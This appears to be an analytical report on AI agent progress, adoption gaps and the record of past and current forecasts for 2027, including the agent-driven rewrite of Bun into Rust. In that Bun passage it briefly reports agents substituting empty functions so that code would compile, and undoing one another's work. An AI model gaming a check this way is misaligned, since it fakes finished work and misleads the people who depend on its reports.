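This limit lasts only while people do the later stages. The company that He and colleagues studied gave much of its reviewing to AI within a year. If agents become good enough to review code and manage releases, the elasticity measured up to early 2026 will be a poor guide to 2027, and finished output could quickly catch up with the amount of code being written.

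Even then, people would have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in the use of new apps in their first three months. Either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for some of the missing benefit.

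### Agents are spreading faster than profits

Surveys of companies show the same gap on a larger scale. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%, although eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive.

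Agent use is limited within each kind of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports on a survey that drew 1,719 responses in May and June 2026. Only 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A large firm can therefore count as "scaling agents" even if most of its staff never use one.

The share of organisations reporting any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37%, which suggests that few additional firms began to profit from AI during a year in which models improved a great deal. But a firm whose gain from AI tripled would count the same in both years, and the measure would miss firms that passed their savings on to customers through lower prices.

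### How long agents run before a person steps in

Anthropic's records from Claude Code show how much independence people give an agent in practice. The agent typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. That figure had barely changed in several months. In the longest-running sessions, however, the time grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, Anthropic reported in February 2026.

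Run times that rose from 25 to 45 minutes in three months were doubling about every 3.5 months, almost exactly the recent pace of METR's time horizon. The match is probably a coincidence, since METR's horizon doesn't measure run time. Anthropic also found that run times rose smoothly through several model releases, which suggests that the increase came partly from users learning to leave the agent alone.

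Anthropic reports that its staff stepped in an average of 5.4 times per agent session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models and more trusting users could both have contributed to the drop, and the averages don't show how much each did. A forecast that agents will run for longer in 2027 could therefore come true even if only users' habits change.

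### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

Averages can hide what an expert with a large budget can do with agents. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded over 22 million times a month. In May 2026 he used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took eleven days, with up to 64 agents running at once on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

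Sumner did substantial work himself. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, then watched the agents for most of the eleven days. When they went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing a folder began undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked agents to get the code to compile, they substituted empty functions for those that wouldn't compile, so he told other agents to reject such workarounds.

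The checking was unusually good too. Two agents reviewed each piece of work, seeing only the changes and looking for reasons they were wrong. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a third language, so the same tests worked on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all six platforms.

The tests didn't catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. The new version was still a preview in July, but it was already in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, inspected the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found signs that it was running on the unreleased version of Bun.

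The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year by hand, so the agents would have cost about $55,000 per engineer-year saved, plus his own time. That is cheap if his estimate is right, but he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

Three working years is about 6,000 hours, or 150 times the working-week horizon that METR found in November. The port is still compatible with METR's figure because the work averages about four hours for each of the 1,448 files, well within agents' time horizon. The compiler and the tests then showed where the pieces didn't fit together. Agents can finish a project far longer than their time horizon when people can divide it this way, but most large projects don't start with a complete working version to copy.

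### Two research papers that the experts rejected

Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect gradual change, took part in a test on work that is much harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and those researchers could judge the results as experts on exactly those questions.

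Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 for model usage and extra credits for experiments. People stepped in to repair the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including fixing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

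The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, then gave up on them after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both used less than half of their model budget, so a bigger budget alone wouldn't have helped.

AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviews reliably distinguish good research from bad, companies could use them as a score for reinforcement learning. That could bring fast progress on the kind of work where agents are weakest. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

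The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex harness failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. But both models are older than the best ones available in November, and nobody has yet published the same test on those.

### What single projects can establish

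The Bun rewrite shows that agents can translate half a million lines of working code. But Sumner's account doesn't show how often such an attempt would succeed, because people rarely write about the ones they abandon. Other companies also lacked his access to the model. Gergely mentions in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

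Two failures are much weaker evidence that something is impossible. If agents could write an acceptable paper 30% of the time, they would fail twice in a row 49% of the time. At a 50% success rate, they would do so 25% of the time. The detailed reviews are more informative than the count. They show that both agents failed because of similar errors of judgment and that neither came close to acceptance.

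Single projects are most useful to a forecaster as early warnings. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* argues for testing what agents can do even while it is expensive, because those abilities might soon be widespread. If an agent wrote a paper in 2027 that experts on its question accepted, that would be important news even if it cost $100,000, but it would be little evidence of how many researchers could use such an agent that year.

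### Why adoption can be slow while agents improve fast

The Bun port needed an excellent test suite, an expert who knew the code, and a budget that few teams have. A firm without these can't get the same result from the same model. It can write more tests, reorganise its reviews and train its staff, but the model may improve several times before the firm has finished.

If the share of large firms scaling agents grows as much as it did last year, measured in either percentage points or log-odds, it will reach 53% to 55% by mid-2027. The length of the tasks agents can do would grow eightfold over the same twelve months if it doubled every four months.

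Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against fast progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow gains in capability are equally likely. The forecaster also thinks profits would stay flat for a year with 70% probability if gains are fast and 80% if they are slow. Flat profits should then raise the forecaster's probability of slow gains only from 50% to 53%.

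## How past forecasts of agent progress turned out

Since early 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI models would improve on tests. Over the same period, several company leaders and investors expected agents to change ordinary work sooner than they did. The record covers less than two years, and most of the people who scored these forecasts had also made them.

### What the expert panel expected

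The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that collects monthly forecasts from over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which is enough to show they were trying but not enough to build a model for every question.

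The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included two questions about METR's time horizon. The best 80% horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

| Group | Best 80% horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | Year AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more (median) |
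|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast and just short of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. If Naam's figure of four hours for the same model is right, the model had already passed all three forecasts.

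The lower figure also makes Mythos Preview look less like a jump. It puts the model one doubling above the previous best instead of two, so the model is about two months ahead of a four-month doubling trend instead of six months ahead.

The experts' forecast looks like an extrapolation of the older trend. The survey began 8.4 months before the end of the year. Over that time, a 1.5-hour horizon would grow to 3.4 hours, the experts' median, if it doubled every seven months, and to 6.4 hours if it doubled every four months. The panelists may not have calculated it this way, but their forecast matched the long-run trend, even though horizons had been growing much faster for two years.

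The experts' longer-term forecasts were even more cautious. Even at a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by September 2027, well before their median forecast of 2030. Either they expected progress to slow markedly, or they thought the question was harder than METR's measure because it covers tasks of eight hours "or more".

### Tests and revenue beat most forecasts

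Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
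|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
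| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. He had also expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030. He forecast a gain of about 4.2 in log-odds between the end of 2026 and 2030. The score actually rose by 3.2 in the first nine months of 2026, about four times as fast as he had forecast.

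He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also overlooked that early gains on a test look small in percentages but not in log-odds.

It can take more than a year to notice that a forecast midway between two trends is wrong. If time horizons double every four months, and a forecaster predicts the midpoint, in doublings, between that pace and one doubling every seven months, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year and 2.4 after two. METR's measurement error could hide the gap after the first year.

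The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. An AI model appears to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. He had assumed that answering hard questions with known answers was much easier than having new ideas, which is also a common reason for thinking that agents will struggle with research.

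Todd's ranking of the groups doesn't hold for every question. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected agents to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as experts had. So forecasters who underestimated progress in 2025 may not be underestimating it for 2027.

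### Revenue grew while employment and GDP barely moved

Forecasters have underestimated annualised revenue, a company's current revenue scaled up to a full year, more than any other economic measure. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion by late summer, up from about $30 billion at the start of the year. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion in September 2026, but according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

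Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 looks too high. If revenue keeps growing at its January-to-August pace, OpenAI and Anthropic will reach about $195 billion in December, so even this forecast may turn out close.

Forecasts of slow change were right about employment and GDP. Most forecasters expected no large effect on either by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. Revenue could grow this fast without moving GDP much, because $105 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP.

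This success is weaker evidence for the gradual camp than it seems, because Todd expected rapid progress in capabilities and still made the same forecast about jobs. He wrote in 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." The success does suggest that anyone who forecasts a visible effect on employment by December 2027 needs to explain why the delay would end that year.

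### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Many people in the industry called 2025 the year of agents. Leonis Newsletter's *Our Predictions for 2026* (2026), written by investors, admits it was too optimistic, since agent systems largely flopped that year. *AI 2027* was more accurate, predicting that agents would impress people in selected examples but prove unreliable in practice and struggle to gain widespread use.

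Forecasts of shopping by agents also came too early. In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that a major retailer would report that more than 5% of its online sales came from purchases by agents, and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5 billion. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this as a miss because it found no evidence that either figure had been reached.

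Company leaders have made bolder claims about programming. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would probably have an AI capable of working as a mid-level engineer that year. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

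Amodei's claim is hard to score because the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much more software gets released. In Demirer and colleagues' study, programmers who had adopted every kind of AI tool wrote 17.3 times as many lines but released only 1.3 times as much software. If they still typed as much by hand as before, AI wrote 94% of their code. Their results could therefore be used to argue either that the forecast came true or that little had changed.

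Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. This is a useful correction, but the range is wide. By that rule, something a company promises for June 2027 could arrive on time or as late as mid-2028.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027, one of the boldest, can't be scored yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all and puts the chance of its coming true at about 6%.

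Some forecasts of test scores were also too high. In early 2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 72%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by the middle of the year, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Forecasters overestimated progress on this test, which models had mostly solved, but underestimated it on tests that models mostly failed.

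Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts have erred in both directions. In early 2025 he thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August, which was too fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that he later guessed too low. He had expected agents' 50% horizon on easy-to-check programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now estimates 20 times. That five-fold error equals about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months. The large difference between the two kinds of task also helps explain how agents could finish the Bun rewrite while failing at much shorter jobs.

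The forecasts that missed have tended to underestimate progress on work that software can check, and to overestimate it where success depends on customers, messy instructions or changes in how companies operate. SWE-bench Verified is an exception.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* grade their scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to superintelligence in 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI as capable as people, but their medians were somewhat later, so they expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario. A forecaster can, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the date is more likely than not to be after 2029.

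*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares actual progress with the AI 2027 scenario using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. If the scenario puts an event 12 months after publication and it takes 18 months, the multiplier is 12/18, or 0.67.

For example, the scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months. Dividing two by six gives a pace one third of the predicted one. If an event due after 24 months had also been four months late, the pace would have been 86% of the predicted one. Pace estimates based on the first few months can therefore make a short delay look very serious.

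An outside reader's review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found a similar delay. It reported that everything the scenario had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, about a month late. Five months of forecast progress therefore took about six months, which is 0.83 times the forecast pace.

The authors' overall figure has risen since their first grading:

| Date of grading | Pace relative to *AI 2027* |
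|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% |
| July 2026, preliminary | about 75% |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% |

The February figure depended on how they averaged the predictions. They preferred to combine them by category, such as revenue or computing power, which gave 58% to 66%. Giving every prediction equal weight produced a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Growth was therefore roughly on schedule compared with the model run, but about a third slower than the published curve.

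Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give the August range in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise since February came from changes they made to the list of predictions. They removed the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the scenario's worst overestimates.

Dropping one bad result can raise an average a lot. If five categories have paces of 1.1, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.66, or 0.78 without the last one. Dropping old predictions is reasonable because they are weak evidence of the current pace, but the rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much.

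The sharpest criticism, quoted on Second Thoughts, is that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, while AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. That is a fair answer about usefulness to customers, but revenue doesn't show whether AI is speeding up research, which drives the second half of the scenario.

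That measure has since gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was speeding up progress in November 2026 as much as the scenario had predicted it would about five months later. The two comparisons use different methods, and AI may really have become much more useful to researchers between them. But a measure that can change this much within a year is too uncertain to support a precise forecast.

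The scenario also made political and social predictions, some of which were less accurate. It predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort, but by August 2026 this had apparently not happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where the survey chosen to measure it showed no change.

If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the explosive phase that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This simple correction holds the pace constant, so it doesn't account for changes in the growth of computing power or in how much AI helps researchers. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range shifted to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

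### Why these scores can mislead

Forecasters like questions about benchmarks because the answers are clear, but models quickly approach the maximum score on many of them. A test that models mostly fail leaves far more room for a forecast to be too low than too high. When a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, the score exaggerates the forecaster's error further. The FrontierMath result is good evidence that Todd underestimated progress, but a miss of 62 percentage points doesn't measure by how much.

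A review of forecasts whose dates have not passed will also find more that were too slow than too fast, even if the errors are evenly balanced in the end. Suppose someone predicts in 2025 that AI will score 97% on a test in 2030. If AI reaches that score early, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030. The same applies to the researchers' forecast of a major mathematical result in 2054.

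A forecast can include a number and still be hard to score. *2026 predictions*, by Tunguz, forecast that agents would carry out work of eight hours or more by late 2026, but it gave no success rate. METR's 50% horizon had passed eight hours by February, while its 80% horizon was still only three or four hours in May. Tunguz also assumed a doubling time of seven months starting from one hour, which gives 3.3 hours after a year. If the forecast counts as correct, it is because progress was faster than he assumed.

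Asking a panel to decide the outcome doesn't entirely solve the problem. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually pick each one. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first presented the answers as probabilities and corrected this after readers objected. An expected share of votes can differ a lot from a probability, since someone who expects 70% of the panel to choose "slow" may be almost certain that "slow" will win the vote.

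Test sets also change between a forecast and its outcome. METR moved to a new suite in November 2026, seven months after LEAP asked about horizons at the end of the year. When METR last changed its suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. A change of that size would turn a horizon of 3.4 hours into 5.3 hours without any progress by the agents. The forecasts for December 2026 could look accurate or inaccurate depending on which suite METR uses.

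The number of forecasts can also make the record look stronger than it is. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and company revenue all depend partly on how fast the best models improve. Five independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, would all miss in the same direction only one time in 16, but we should expect this if all five depend on a single trend. The forecasts since 2025 are therefore better evidence that people misjudged the trend after 2024 than that forecasters always underestimate AI.

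Forecasters who grade their own predictions have some discretion in how they do it. State of AI Report (2026) acknowledges this and publishes a reason for each verdict. Of the 69 forecasts it has graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Most of the misses had the right direction but the wrong timing, such as a 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. A timing error of a year would still make a forecast about the next twelve months wrong.

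### Current forecasts for 2027

In August 2026, the three authors of the *Q2.5* update still disagreed by more than two years about when AI would automate programming. They defined an automated coder as an AI that the leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. The dates below assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
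|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved by two years over eight months in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported a shift from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the median was November 2027. Because it has changed so much, the median is best treated as a summary of the latest evidence that could be heavily revised again.

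That revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

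They reached these dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research judgment, staff's reported productivity and the share of work that Claude leads gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

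METR's estimate had surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either the model or the measurement may have been wrong.

Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a speed-up this large, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After METR's report, the probability should rise to 25%. Lifland and colleagues moved much further than this because they concluded that their model had been mistaken. How much to trust their new dates therefore depends mostly on how strong METR's partly redacted evidence is.

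Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thinks a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027, but he puts the chance a little below 50%. He warns that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He thinks much of the reaction to METR's report comes from people making updates they should have made months earlier.

The forecasts sound more comparable than they are, because each uses its own milestone:

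| Source | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Zvi, November 2026 | The same | Under 50% in 2027, but not far under |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
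| State of AI Report, 2026 | An autonomous AI team sets its own agenda and beats human-led model research with equal time and computing power | Within about a year, no probability given |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | An agent halves its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, with the same model | Within about a year, no probability given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI succeeds on 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more | 50% by 2030 |
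| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that artificial general intelligence exists | 80% before 2100. If so, a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |

The State of AI Report's forecast about an autonomous research team could come true well before a superhuman AI researcher exists, because a team of agents might win a single contest in a narrow area while the company still needs people for everything else. The report's forecast about learning from customers is more modest but more informative about ordinary work, because it would test Karpathy's objection that agents don't learn on the job. Halving the failure rate is very roughly equivalent to doubling the time horizon, or four months of progress, but the forecast requires this to happen without a new model.

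Another of the report's forecasts is "AGI 2027". It doesn't define AGI, so almost any outcome could count as a hit or a miss. If the report's other eight forecasts do as well as its past ones, about four will come true in full.

The AI Futures Project and the expert panel disagree the most. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a lower standard of skill than the one Lifland and colleagues use, which is beating the top experts at nearly everything. The panel's medians imply only about a 20% chance of meeting the lower standard by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance of meeting the higher one before 2028.

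Part of this gap comes from timing and wording. The panel answered six months before METR's assessment, and was asked about a system that anyone can buy and that most panelists recognise as generally intelligent. A company could have such a system internally for some time before it met both conditions. These differences might explain a delay of a year or two, but not more than a decade, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

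Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or slow the development of the most capable models, but their forecast for 2027 applies only if companies don't. If companies did slow down and no superhuman AI researcher appeared by December 2027, the outcome wouldn't show whether the forecast had been wrong.

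## Making and scoring a forecast for the coming year

The forecast that "agents will improve only incrementally in 2027" is too vague to score. In December 2027, one person could defend it by pointing to an index that rose at its usual rate, another could dispute it by pointing to agents that finish most of the tasks they used to fail, and both could be right. To test the claim, a forecaster has to replace it with questions that each have one answer.

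### From a claim to a question

Each question needs a measure, a date, a source and a rule for what happens if the test changes. Here are two possible questions:

| | General capability | Work inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Best ECI score of any model the public can use | Share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish without help |
| Threshold | At least 22 points above GPT-6 Astra | More than 60% |
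| Date | Models released by September 2027, with scores read a month later | October 2027 |
| Source | Epoch AI's index page | OpenAI's first report that covers the month |
| If the test changes | Compare both models on the new version | Require the same gain in log-odds from OpenAI's revised figure for October 2026 |
| If nobody publishes a result | Cancel the question | Cancel the question |

These questions test two meanings of "incrementally". The ECI would pass its threshold only if progress sped up, while OpenAI's agents could pass theirs even if progress slowed to half its recent pace. Someone who expects progress to stay on trend should therefore answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

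A forecast also needs a measure that isn't already near its maximum. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. Repeating that poll in 2027 would reveal almost nothing about further progress, because the share can hardly rise.

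Some of the most relevant forecasts are hard to score. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. A forecast that AI will supply most of the central ideas for a model in 2027 would address the dispute over self-improvement more directly than any benchmark does. But its score would depend on which researchers OpenAI asked and what they counted as central.

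### When the test changes

The rule for changed tests matters because a model's score, and its gap to other models, can differ between versions of an index. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, 0.3 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.5 less than Claude Fable 5.1. On the version Artificial Analysis used in its September review, GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. By mid-November, GPT-6 Astra's score was about 57, according to Artificial Analysis' review of GPT-6.2 Astra (2026).

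A forecast that GPT-6 Astra would score 60 would have been right or wrong depending on which version was used. Forecasting the gap between two models is usually safer, but it wouldn't have helped here, because GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3 points on one version and six on another. The ECI is less prone to this problem because Epoch AI anchors its scale to the scores of two older models.

For OpenAI's tasks, the rule in the table requires a gain of 1.02 in log-odds, which is the gain from 35% to 60%. If OpenAI changes its method and revises the October 2026 figure from 35% to 30%, the same gain puts the new threshold at 54%. If it revises the figure to 40%, the threshold becomes 65%.

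The forecaster should also specify in the question whose score counts. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, for example, it highlighted the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, as EconoTimes notes, rather than the 62.7% from the standard harness. The tasks scored can also differ between models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a comparison on a test of professional work in which GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2's covered only 113, because a fallback model had handled the other nine.

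### A first example: the ECI in September 2027

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the ECI at its release in September 2026. The forecast for 2027 depends on which rate one expects:

| Pace | Points a year | September 2027 | End of December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before April 2024 | 8 | 175 | 178 |
| Recent trend | 15 | 182 | 187 |
| 1.4 times the recent trend | 21 | 188 | 195 |
| 1.9 times the recent trend | 28.5 | about 195 | 205 |

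The 1.9 comes from METR's study of Anthropic and is based only on that company's own index. Applying it to the best models from all companies assumes that the others speed up as much, that none of Anthropic's gain came from catching up, and that the cause will last. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If so, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would require spending to keep growing unusually fast in 2027. The bottom row is therefore more useful as a test of the acceleration view than as a central forecast.

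In the scores Epoch AI lists for record-setting models since September 2024, with GPT-6 Astra added, the best score rose by between 11.5 and 18.5 points in every twelve-month period. Starting from 167, a normal year would therefore bring the best score to roughly between 178 and 186.

Re-estimating scores adds a little more uncertainty. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, one point lower than at launch. The models' confidence intervals are wider than this one-point change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166.

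Suppose the errors in both the steady view's forecast of 182 and the faster view's forecast of 195 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A score of 185 would then be about six times as likely under the steady view as under the faster one, and a score of 192 would favour the faster view by the same ratio. A score of 188 or 189 would hardly favour either. Revising a score by one point would change these ratios by a factor of about 1.7, which matters near the middle, but a score of 180 would still strongly favour the steady view.

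Someone who gave the two views equal chances should put about 86% on the faster one after a score of 192. Ord's estimate of 1.4 times the old pace would also produce a score around 188, so a result in the middle could mean a mild acceleration. A score below about 178 would be evidence of a slowdown.

The starting point also shouldn't give forecasters credit for gains they already know about. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, and both models appear to have overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. On the recent trend, the best score would have reached about 170 by then. A forecaster who writes the question in December already knows about this part of the year's gain.

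A single index can also hide differences that matter for agents. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores equals about five months of progress. The software score is more relevant to a forecast about coding agents, but it uses fewer benchmarks and will probably be noisier.

### A second example: tasks of four to eight hours

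In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, up from 13% in March. That is a gain of 1.28 in log-odds over seven months, or 2.2 a year. Adding a full year's gain, half of it or a quarter of it to October's log-odds of −0.62 gives three scenarios:

| Pace in log-odds | Share finished in October 2027 | Chance of exceeding 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as March to October 2026 | 83% | 97% |
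| Half | 62% | 55% |
| A quarter | 48% | 21% |

The last column allows for results that scatter around each scenario, with a typical miss of 0.6 in log-odds. At half the recent pace, for example, the share would usually end up between 47% and 75%.

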